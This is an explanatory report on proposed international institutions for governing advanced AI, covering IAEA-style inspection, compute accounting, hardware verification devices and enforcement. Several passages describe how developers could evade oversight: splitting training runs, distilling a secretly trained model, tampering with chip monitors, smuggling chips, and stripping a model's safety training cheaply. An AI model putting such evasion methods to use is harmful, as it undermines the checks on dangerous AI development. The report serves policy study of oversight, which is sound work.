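# Proposals for physical or symbolic institutions to govern advanced AI

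## What a governing institution for AI would be, and how one is created

Institutions for governing advanced AI are bodies through which people would study, regulate, share or restrain today's most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors. A few exist, but most have only been proposed. The proposals range from a corps of inspectors to an assembly of citizens chosen by lot. They all share the idea of a recognised centre that governments, companies and the public would turn to for facts, rules, permission or moral advice.

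The argument for a central institution starts from the fact that people anywhere can use or misuse a model trained in one country, so a state that regulates its own developers well can still be harmed by what others release. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made this argument and added that rivalry worsens the problem, because governments hesitate to slow their own companies while competitors press ahead. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) points to a different difficulty, which is that a small number of private companies now make many of the important decisions about what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. An institution that can command only states can influence those decisions only indirectly.

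A physical institution is a body whose role depends on a site and its contents. The usual example is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory in Geneva, where physicists go because the accelerators are there. An AI counterpart might hold a computing centre or a store of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever has them to run it. A symbolic institution draws its influence from what it represents, without legal power or hardware. For example, Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. It did not require any company to change anything, and any influence it has comes from his office as pope.

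Many institutions are partly physical and partly symbolic, and opinions differ on the value of symbolic standing alone. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) warned that a badly designed central body could become a "brittle dinosaur", impressive to look at but of little consequence. Chesterman takes a more favourable view of weak beginnings. He writes that human-rights norms took hold in the twentieth century largely because states deliberately started with undemanding commitments that many could join. This suggests that symbolic standing can develop into obligation, though in the case of human rights the process took decades.

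### The jobs people want done

Seven jobs recur in the proposals. Most have a precedent in another field, and proposers usually borrow the precedent's name and design, as in "an IPCC for AI" or "a CERN for AI".

| Job | What it would involve for AI | A body that does it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific agreement | Regular reports on what AI can do and what risks it carries | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
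| Setting rules | Safety standards, and help for states that adopt them | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Inspecting | Audits of developers, checks on large data centres | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Joint research | Shared computers and staff, for safety work or for building AI itself | CERN |
| Sharing benefits | Access for countries that cannot build or afford the best systems | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance |
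| Keeping records | Registers of systems, chips and accidents; archives of old models | The trade database under the endangered-species convention |
| Lending legitimacy | A public judgement on what is acceptable, from a body people trust | UNESCO's World Heritage programme |

Much of this list took shape in 2023. That spring Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, co-founders of the AI company OpenAI, called for an "IAEA for superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds the best human experts at almost every task). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

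Ho and ten co-authors, some of them at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, introduced the discussion's first widely used vocabulary that July. They identified eight functions, four of which concern science and technology: doing safety research, building consensus on risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. They grouped these functions into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would report on the science. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check that states follow them. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI for societies that the market serves badly, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to companies' models.

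They had doubts about all four institutions, and those doubts still look well founded. The IPCC's most recent assessment at the time involved 234 scientists and drew on 14,000 papers, while a commission on AI would have had far less research to summarise. They thought a commission with broad political membership would find it harder to agree, so a smaller and less official panel might do better. A standards organisation would have to give states a reason to join. One idea was to ban AI imports from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from places without civil-aviation certification. Any system the Collaborative built that was strong enough to defend the world against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous in the hands of anyone who copied it. Companies might refuse to give the Safety Project access to their models, and the project might draw safety researchers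 away from the companies where they were most useful.

Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, went through the literature and found forty-nine proposals for new bodies, which they sorted into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
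- joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

Emergency response was the main addition to the earlier list. Its precedents include the World Health Organization's outbreak alerts. The two reviewers concluded that most of the forty-nine proposals were vague and did not specify what attributes the institution would need to do its work.

They also pointed out that a new institution is only one option. A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate at home and let the effects spread abroad. Lawyers can apply existing international law to AI, or states can extend the mandate of an existing body. Governments had been moving towards these easier options for years, and the United States towards non-binding agreements instead of treaties. Anyone who proposes a new agency by analogy with one founded in the 1950s has to take this trend into account.

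Record-keeping and legitimacy barely appear as separate functions in either scheme. Maas and Villalobos mention a proposed observatory that would keep a database of AI incidents and a register of important systems, but they class it under science. They set aside organisations that gather data or promote norms because, at the time, people rarely suggested them as models for AI. Model archives, citizens' assemblies and moral authorities are therefore newer or more unusual cases and have been analysed less.

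### Five legal routes

The way founders create a body largely fixes whom it can bind.

A treaty creates an intergovernmental organisation with its own legal personality, members and budget. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning they confirm their signature through their own constitutional procedures. Its obligations apply to companies only when a member state turns them into domestic law. The organisation cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications.

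An institution's founding treaty can enter into force quickly. A conference at UN headquarters approved the IAEA's statute on 23 October 1956, states could sign it from 26 October, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the IAEA's *Statute* page and the text in CIL's *1956 Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1956). This took nine months even though the statute required eighteen ratifications, including those of at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, so that the agency could not begin with only states that had no reactors. CERN took nearly fifteen months. Twelve states signed its convention on 1 July 1953, and it entered into force on 29 September 1954, which CERN (2014) treats as the laboratory's founding date. The last step was ratification by France and West Germany, according to CERN's *The European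 Organization for Nuclear Research is born*. A provisional organisation existed in the meantime.

Those two were relatively quick, and their dates leave out the negotiations before signature. Cihon and colleagues cite the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The number of parties matters a great deal. Nineteen countries agreed on a round of tariff cuts in eight months in 1947, while the round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months. Talks also take longer when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, or when industry knows far more than governments do, and both are true of AI.

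An institution may acquire the powers it is known for long after its founding treaty enters into force. The IAEA opened in 1957 and adopted its first safeguards document in 1961. It took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and a 1997 protocol strengthened its powers of verification, meaning checks by outsiders that a state is doing what it has declared. Maas and Villalobos cite critics who doubt that there will be forty years to develop an AI institution in this way.

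A UN General Assembly resolution needs a vote but not ratification. It can set up a panel or forum inside the UN system and fund it from the UN's budget, but it cannot require states to act on the panel's findings, and it has even less power over companies. The wording of the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, illustrates these limits. Chesterman observes that states committed themselves to bring their digital laws into line with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which grew out of the compact, first met in July 2026, 22 months after the compact was adopted.

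Governments can also create an institution with almost no formal instruments. The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, during a banking crisis. It is based on a memorandum of understanding, and the Bank for International Settlements hosts and funds it. Its members cooperate because they see a reason to, which may be enough for an urgent problem.

National law gives the strongest control over companies, since a state can fine them, license them or cut off their supply of chips. Legislation can take years. The European Union, whose regulations bind companies directly as national law does, proposed its AI Act in 2021 and adopted it in 2024, and most provisions were due to apply two years after that. An executive can act within weeks, but its measures are easier to reverse. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of certain advanced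 models; its successor declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. Britain and the United States both launched AI safety institutes around the time of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and two years later both had renamed them.

Private founders need only money, a registered foundation or company, and a set of contracts, so they can create an institution in weeks. However, it binds only those who sign. A developer could promise to deposit its old models in an archive or to admit auditors, and a court could enforce that promise for as long as the contract runs. The researcher Rumman Chowdhury has proposed a governing body for generative AI that the companies would fund without conditions and that could halt the use of a model. A contract would give it that power only over companies that had agreed in advance. The companies whose models most needed halting might well not agree, so the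 body would need a law to cover those that didn't.

Finally, a religious body can act on its own authority. A pope, for example, can issue an encyclical or appoint a commission without any other government's consent. Believers may feel bound in conscience by these acts, but states and companies are free to ignore them.

Founders sometimes start an institution informally and make it official later. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began as a fairly loose arrangement and became the World Trade Organization (WTO). Some scholars have suggested the same path for AI, with an informal forum that becomes official once its members trust it. This plan is sensible if there is enough time, but the trade system took almost half a century to make the change.

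### Why the seat matters

An intergovernmental organisation must be based on some state's territory, so it signs a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the host on premises, immunities and access. The immunities keep the host's police and courts out of the organisation's buildings and official business. UIA's *International Associations Statutes Series* (1988) explains that a 1947 UN convention on the privileges of specialised agencies has been the usual template, but that smaller bodies have to define their own terms with the host, sometimes in an annex to their constitution.

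The best-known agreement is between the United Nations and the United States. The two sides concluded it on 26 June 1947, and it came into force that November, according to the treaty-series text, *11 UNTS 11* (1947). Section 10 lets the United Nations exclude people from the headquarters district in New York. Section 11 bars American authorities at every level from impeding the travel of members' representatives to and from the district. Excerpts in the Los Angeles Times' *1947 Accord Between U.S., U.N* (1988) show that this protection extends to recognised non-governmental organisations.

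The host country nevertheless controls who enters its territory. The United Nations and the United States were already arguing about this in 1953. Legal papers for the new Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, set out the UN's position that it could not accept Washington's claim to have reserved a right to bar people on security grounds, because that would let one party revoke any right in the agreement at will. The question is still open in practice. In September 2026 the United States denied visas to a high-level Palestinian delegation to the General Assembly for the second year running, the Associated Press reported in Newsday's *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* (2026). The State Department cited, among other things, Palestinian legal action against Israel in international courts. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, urged Washington in *UNGA81/Palestine*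 to reconsider in light of its duties as host. Days later Iranian state media reported that the United States had refused visas to members of President Masoud Pezeshkian's party, including his communications team, according to the Jamaica Observer's *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members* (2026).

None of this shut the Palestinians out completely. Diplomats with existing accreditation could still attend, and the year before, President Mahmoud Abbas had spoken by video. Such workarounds may be adequate for a debating chamber, but they would be much less useful for a laboratory or an archive, where members join to get access to the machines, or for an inspectorate whose staff must include nationals of rival powers. The states with the most computing power are the obvious hosts for a physical AI institution, but they are also the states their rivals would least like to depend on for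 visas. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international AI organisation in 2018 and wanted a neutral host country for roughly this reason.

### One centre or many

The oldest dispute in the field is whether any of these bodies should have authority over the others. Cihon and colleagues treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade, under the WTO, is near the centralised end, while environmental policy is spread across hundreds of agreements.

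The history of hydrofluorocarbons makes the case for a single central institution better than the general arguments do. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to these chemicals, which do not damage ozone but are potent greenhouse gases. The ozone regime was thus promoting chemicals that the climate regime needed to suppress. No body had the authority to settle the conflict, and almost three decades passed before an amendment resolved it. The Carnegie paper, which favours many bodies, concedes that AI presents a similar conflict, because a programme that spreads access to powerful models works against one that tries to keep them from people who would misuse them.

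Dividing governance among many bodies also favours those with more power and resources. Poor states and charities cannot staff every meeting. Powerful states can move an issue between forums until they find one that suits them. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, moving it out of a UN development body and eventually into the WTO over the protests of developing states. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues suspected that AI companies were doing something similar, because leading firms had joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and seemed to give UN meetings less priority.

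They weighed this against the slowness of treaty-making and the brittleness of the institutions it produces. A single body is easier for lobbyists to target. If it fails in public, it can discredit better proposals for years, and if it survives but works poorly, it can block them. It must also choose between broad membership and strong obligations. The drafters of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States left anyway. They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues would be worth having, that a poor one would be worse than none, and that fragmentation would probably persist for the time being.

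By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment had stopped expecting a single institution to govern AI. It expected a "regime complex", political scientists' term for a set of overlapping bodies on one subject with none in charge, as already exists for climate change. It argued that different jobs need different members, since a scientific report benefits from including everyone, while some security measures are feasible only among a few states that trust each other. Its most persuasive argument is that a binding treaty would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term, whereas a collection of codes, clubs and modest agencies can start without one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives part of the reason a treaty is so difficult, which is that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to unite governments around a shared view of the danger.

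Events so far fit Carnegie's view. Chesterman reports that UN members at their 2024 summit had neither the desire nor the money for an ambitious institutional design. But dissatisfied states are also building rival institutions, which is one of the drawbacks Carnegie listed. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, codes fifteen AI governance bodies and agreements by who may join and what they emphasise. Four were open to every state, including China's new organisation in Shanghai, which was then still a proposal. Those that screen members by shared values also stressed rights and safety, while those open to all gave more room to sovereignty and development. The pattern is only suggestive, because the fifteen are a selection and the scores are the team's own judgements,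 but it fits a world drifting towards two centres with many smaller bodies around them.

Whether a single body is better than several probably depends on the job, though both sides tend to argue about AI governance as a whole. Disagreement between two scientific panels is a nuisance, but readers may learn something from it. Two inspectorates with different member states leave gaps where a developer can put a data centre to avoid inspection. Cihon and colleagues allowed for a narrow central body with authority over large-scale computing hardware and little else. A single body would add most in inspection, which is also the job that would require states to give foreigners the most access.

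## An inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for an "IAEA for superintelligence" in one paragraph of OpenAI's blog post *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023). An international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as compute (the computing power used to train and run AI). It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and limit how widely developers released their systems.

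The post left most institutional questions open, including who would belong to the agency and what would happen to a developer that refused an inspection. Models below the threshold would need no licence or audit, and the agency would focus on threats to human survival, leaving countries to decide matters such as what an AI may say. The three founders thought tracking compute and energy use might make the scheme workable. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of it, and individual countries could then implement it.

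OpenAI has since returned to the idea in a weaker form. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, said the company would support a US-led body that included China and could resemble the IAEA, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He suggested connecting the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre with the safety institutes that other governments are setting up. Britain's institute tests models only by agreement with their developers, so such a network would begin with far less power than the agency described in the 2023 post. It would also need support from a White House that has shown little enthusiasm for global AI governance. By July Altman was asking for a different kind of institution, a US-led forum on standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set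 global AI standards* (2026).

### Three fuller designs

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed four institutions that would support one another. First, national regulators would require companies to give notice of very large training runs, describe their security, report their biggest data centres and share the results of safety tests. An International AI Agency would then align national rules, check that states complied, and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield took this combination from the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear energy and guards against its military use. An American-led partnership of allied governments and companies would also carry out the largest training runs.

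The remaining institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to join. It is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose Article III stops members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that have not accepted IAEA safeguards. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the AI agency had not found compliant. Belfield thinks a few exporters could make this work because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the essential steps of production. Stockpiling would not protect a state for long, since each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. The agreement would not affect ordinary electronics, because only about one chip in 400,000 is one of these advanced AI chips.

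Belfield acknowledged that the agreement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it, much as many states resent the nuclear treaty for allowing only some countries to have the bomb. He also expected progress to be slow, with trial inspections of data centres as the last of five phases. The early phases depended on existing national rules, and US reporting requirements were among the most important. The United States revoked the executive order behind those requirements in January 2025, four months after the date on his paper.

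In 2025 Mark Robinson, a science-diplomacy adviser at Oxford, proposed an International AI Agency that the United Nations would convene. The two leading powers, the United States and China, would take the first step, possibly by 2028, by agreeing on the use of AI in systems that command nuclear weapons. The agency could then start with around seventy staff, a director general and a board of governors, and grow as members came to trust it. Robinson previously led the international agreements team at ITER, the fusion project in France, where he negotiated 74 arrangements worth about $7 billion with members that included China, Russia and the United States, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Mark Robinson*.

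An agreement between the United States and China is appealing because it would cover most of the hardware. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). However, a promise to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions would give an inspectorate little practice, because it does not require anyone to count chips or visit data centres. Neither government is well organised for the talks either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names nine American agencies and offices involved in the subject and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with Beijing. China has a similar problem, though its structure is different. Belfield thought an agency of American allies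 without China was more likely, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip export controls, and Western fear of espionage.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the inspection of companies mainly to national regulators. The organization would set minimum standards and audit whether each state's regulator enforced them. It could also monitor companies for states that asked for help. Certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. A state might also have to write these penalties into its own law before it could be certified. Sanctions are usually difficult because many governments must act together to impose them, but under such laws governments would have to act together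 to avoid imposing them.

Aviation is the main precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration has that power, and it may also bar a country's airlines from American airports if that country's oversight falls short. China and the European Union have related policies. Trager and colleagues also cite research that found treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

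Certification would probably work best on small and medium-sized states. An American regulator can exclude a minor country's airlines with little harm to the United States, but a government that excluded every product containing American or Chinese AI would seriously damage its own economy. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which AI had contributed to a product. The proposal's timetable was also optimistic. States were supposed to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit, but several summits have passed without an agreement.

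All three designs assume that advanced AI should go ahead under supervision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by contrast, is a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence. It relies on much the same methods, tracking chips and limiting computation. It leaves many practical details for later, just as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left each country to settle its inspection arrangements with the IAEA.

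### How nuclear safeguards work

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that a state is not diverting material from civilian use to weapons. The state first declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and gives the agency design information about its plants.

Next comes material accounting. Each plant keeps books on what enters and leaves, and from time to time the operator shuts down the process and measures what is there. The central calculation is simple:

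material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. Its records should show 520 kilograms. If the measured stock is 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for. Some of that gap may be measurement error or material stuck in pipes, so the agency compares it with the expected error and with the amount needed for a weapon, which it puts at eight kilograms for planning purposes.

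Inspectors then check the declaration against the plant. They count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Surface swabs can reveal traces of undeclared work, and satellite images help to find undeclared buildings.

If the inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the board has 35 member states. Thirteen seats are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. The board can call on the state to correct the breach and can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The agency has no further powers, and any sanctions or military action are up to the Council and its members.

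The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept safeguards only at civilian sites they choose to offer, so the IAEA has never had to inspect the leading powers against their will. An AI agency would have to do so from the start, because the largest training runs take place in those countries.

### The same steps for chips and training runs

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | A counterpart for AI |
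|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Stocks of material and designs of plants | Chips owned, large data centres, planned training runs |
| Accounting | Material in, out and in stock | A registry that follows each chip from factory to scrapyard, and a log of the computing it has done |
| Inspection | Measurements, seals, cameras, swabs | Visits to data centres, checks on randomly chosen racks, readings of power and heat |
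| Report | Director general to Board of Governors | Agency to a board of member states |
| Referral | UN Security Council | Security Council, or loss of access to chips or markets |

Belfield thinks a basic version of the registry could rely on reports from six companies: the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors could then visit a sample of data centres and compare serial numbers.

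The accounting step transfers less well to AI. A state that diverts plutonium has to move or process it, which leaves a discrepancy in the material accounts. A chip can be used to train a forbidden model without leaving its registered location. An AI agency would therefore also need records of how many operations the chips had performed, which are much harder to check.

The arithmetic for a training run is:

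chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds)

An inspectorate should be able to find a site large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations, the level that Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny in 2024. A chip that can do 10^15 operations a second and works at 40 per cent of capacity completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. The developer therefore needs roughly 32,000 chips to finish the run in that time. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site uses about 45 megawatts.

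If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, the same capability would take a ninth as much after two years, or about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A developer could produce it in 90 days with about 3,600 chips and five megawatts, or in 180 days with half as many chips and half the power. The run would be far below a threshold of 10^26, so nobody would have to declare it. It would still be just above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but the computation needed would fall below that threshold about a month later.

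Smugglers already deal in quantities of this order. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, and that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the network smuggled more than 5,000 chips. That is a small part of the first cluster in the example but more than the whole of the second.

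How the threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. Belfield wants it to rise so that it always covers only a few leading developers, which makes sense if the aim is to watch whoever is furthest ahead. If the aim is to control a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall by two-thirds every year in this example, and it will soon cover universities and ordinary businesses. A fixed threshold serves neither aim for long, because it covers more and more routine projects as leading developers scale up, and it misses newer models that reach the same capability with less computing power. An agency could still use a high threshold as an early warning, because the first model with a new capability will usually come from a very large training run. Governments would then have perhaps two years to prepare before much smaller groups could match it.

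### What hardware checks can do now

Most verification proposals mention technical devices but don't address whether anyone can build them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades twenty such mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The grades are based on one engineer's reading of the published literature, so they may not reflect classified or unpublished company work.

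Several useful checks are available today. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, network layout and power draw for billing. In one set of tests across ten model designs, software used such signals to distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying to hide what they are doing. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but cannot show whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Customs data can expose some smuggling routes. Ansari also considers physical inspection ready to use, since visiting a data centre requires no new technology.

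Some other checks, such as a chip registry and a location test, need engineering work but no fundamental research. In the location test, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. A few dozen servers would cover the world, and setting up and maintaining the system should cost under $1 million over several years.

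The missing devices are the ones that would show what a chip had done:

- *A tamper-resistant meter.* It would count the operations on each chip. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but its designers meant them for debugging, and an owner could interfere with them.
- *Proof of training.* A developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector would rerun a short stretch to see whether the results matched. Existing methods are not provably secure and do not work at the scale of the largest runs.
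- *Sealed computing.* A protected area of a chip could confirm facts about a program without revealing it. In the systems Ansari reviewed this worked for one AI chip at a time, while a large run uses thousands.
- *Remote off-switches.* A chip would stop or slow down unless an authority kept renewing its licence. Researchers have published designs, but nobody has shown that they would withstand an owner who can take the chip apart.

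The tools that a treaty between rivals would need most are therefore the least mature. Chip companies would need between eighteen months and four years to develop on-chip devices, according to estimates that Ansari cites, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Export controls give governments leverage over chip design only while a few companies make the best chips. Ansari thinks this could end between 2032 and 2036, so work that began now might finish only just before then.

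Ansari argues that the devices should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and should leave traces when a government tampers with its own chips. They would not have to be perfect. The IAEA uses seals in roughly the same way, and a determined state can break those, but not easily without being noticed. A state with good laboratories could defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical. The greater danger is that a government might have a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

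Developers can also avoid the thresholds without tampering with the hardware. They can split a training run among several cloud providers, or secretly train a large model and use its answers to teach a smaller one that falls below the threshold. Start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, but the method weakens the assumption that every important training run happens in one large building.

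### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of using the IAEA as a model. One objection is that AI is software, so model weights, unlike plutonium, can be stolen without the owner losing them and then copied without limit. Defenders such as Mauricio Baker reply that inspectors should monitor the hardware, where the problems might be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already managed. Belfield makes the same argument about training, which needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity.

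The reply is convincing before a model exists but much weaker afterwards. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who developed the case for governing AI through compute, acknowledge that released weights have no nuclear parallel. Gomes reports that researchers removed a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20 of computing, which no threshold would catch. Gomes still wants an institution with a role like the IAEA's, but one that concentrates on checks inside the chips that run models, so that open release could continue under some supervision. For an inspectorate of training runs, developers' security matters as much as the inspections. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company could reliably keep out organised cybercriminals, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

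Another objection is that private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments built the first reactors and bombs, and a treaty does not bind companies directly. Belfield replies that only five to ten companies could carry out frontier training, and that many steps in chip production depend on one to three firms. By comparison, the nuclear goods on the main export-control list have six to 59 manufacturers each. National regulators can license AI companies as they license the operators of nuclear power stations. This objection seems the weakest, at least while the cost of frontier training keeps the number of companies small, although companies have far more money to lobby against inspection than a state laboratory did.

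Separating civil from military use is more difficult. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which is usually between three and five per cent for power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. No comparable measurement distinguishes a chip that is training a medical model from one that is training a cyberweapon, and the same finished model may serve both purposes. Trager and colleagues would leave military AI outside the system, because companies do most frontier development and agreement on civilian rules should come sooner. Others in Hatz's review would look for technical ways to make permitted and forbidden systems easier to tell apart, as negotiators did for missiles. An exemption for military work may be necessary to reach any agreement, but it would also allow a government to avoid inspection of a training run by moving it into a military programme.

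Critics add that governments disagree about the danger. Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply the evidence, so states need not agree in advance. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for instance, which would have put atomic energy under international ownership, is a warning against proposals that make one country's lead permanent. Another work she reviewed argues that the superpowers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after each had become vulnerable to the other. If that is right, Robinson's first agreement may have to wait until the United States and China both believe they could lose a race.

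### Trade and military secrets

An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing can also learn how its owner does it. Trager and colleagues mention a belief that some states used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets, and they expect countries with weaker AI industries to be tempted to use AI inspections in the same way. This is one reason they would leave inspections mainly to national regulators. Other states would then have to trust a regulator that may want its own country's companies to win.

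Fear of losing trade secrets has damaged an inspection regime before, when American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. Belfield would therefore restrict inspectors to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks, where they would look only for tampering with remote monitors. The researcher Yonadav Shavit suggests instead that both sides agree on a neutral cluster they trust and run the checks there. Both approaches depend on monitoring devices that do not yet exist.

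Military secrecy is a harder obstacle for inspectors. Soviet objections to inspections held up arms control for years, and the first agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence that didn't require the other side's permission. Satellites can show a new data centre and its heat, but not what it is computing. Governments are also drawing frontier AI further into secret work. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI wants the United States to require government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models, so that testing can take place in a classified setting. Foreign inspectors would have no access to those tests.

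Another objection is that remote controls on chips could let the countries that make chips switch off other countries' computers. The IAEA has no comparable power over reactors. Some proposals would require a majority of a chosen group of governments to approve each use of the controls, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

### When states break the rules

Belfield rejects the view that the IAEA has failed and says most assessments find it remarkably successful. But its record on detection and enforcement is mixed. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. That experience led to the stronger inspection protocol of 1997.

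Samples that IAEA inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 contradicted the country's account of its plutonium, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council the next year. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The board also referred Syria to the Council in 2011, over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, but the Council took no action. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his *Lawfare* article, Akash Wasil uses the cases of Iran, Syria and Russia to argue that anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI must explain how the new agency would handle such cases.

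The process can take years. Exiles revealed a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council didn't impose its first sanctions on Iran until December 2006. In the worked example, after a four-year delay the cluster needed to build the same system would shrink from 32,000 chips to about 400. Many others could have built it by the time the Council acted against one violator. A finding of breach also does not always lead to a peaceful remedy. The agency's board declared Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

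The Security Council would be an especially poor enforcer for AI, because the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves. Belfield's proposed chip agreement and the trade penalties proposed by Trager and colleagues would avoid the Council and could take effect much faster. Cutting off chips would be a serious threat to most countries, but little threat to the United States, which designs the leading chips, and less of a threat to China as its own chip industry improves.

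## A shared public laboratory modelled on CERN

Under the proposals known as a "CERN for AI", governments would pay for a laboratory of their own and share what it produced, instead of setting up an inspectorate to check what companies build. After the Second World War, physicists were leaving Europe for the United States, and no European country could afford the machines that might have kept them, so twelve countries founded CERN and shared the cost.

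CERN still depends on one very expensive machine, currently the Large Hadron Collider. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories spent a decade designing and building it, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. Physicists who need such a machine have no alternative, which gives their governments a good reason to keep paying. The results also give members little to quarrel over. CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements and requires the laboratory to publish its findings, and knowing the mass of the Higgs boson does not give a country a weapon or product.

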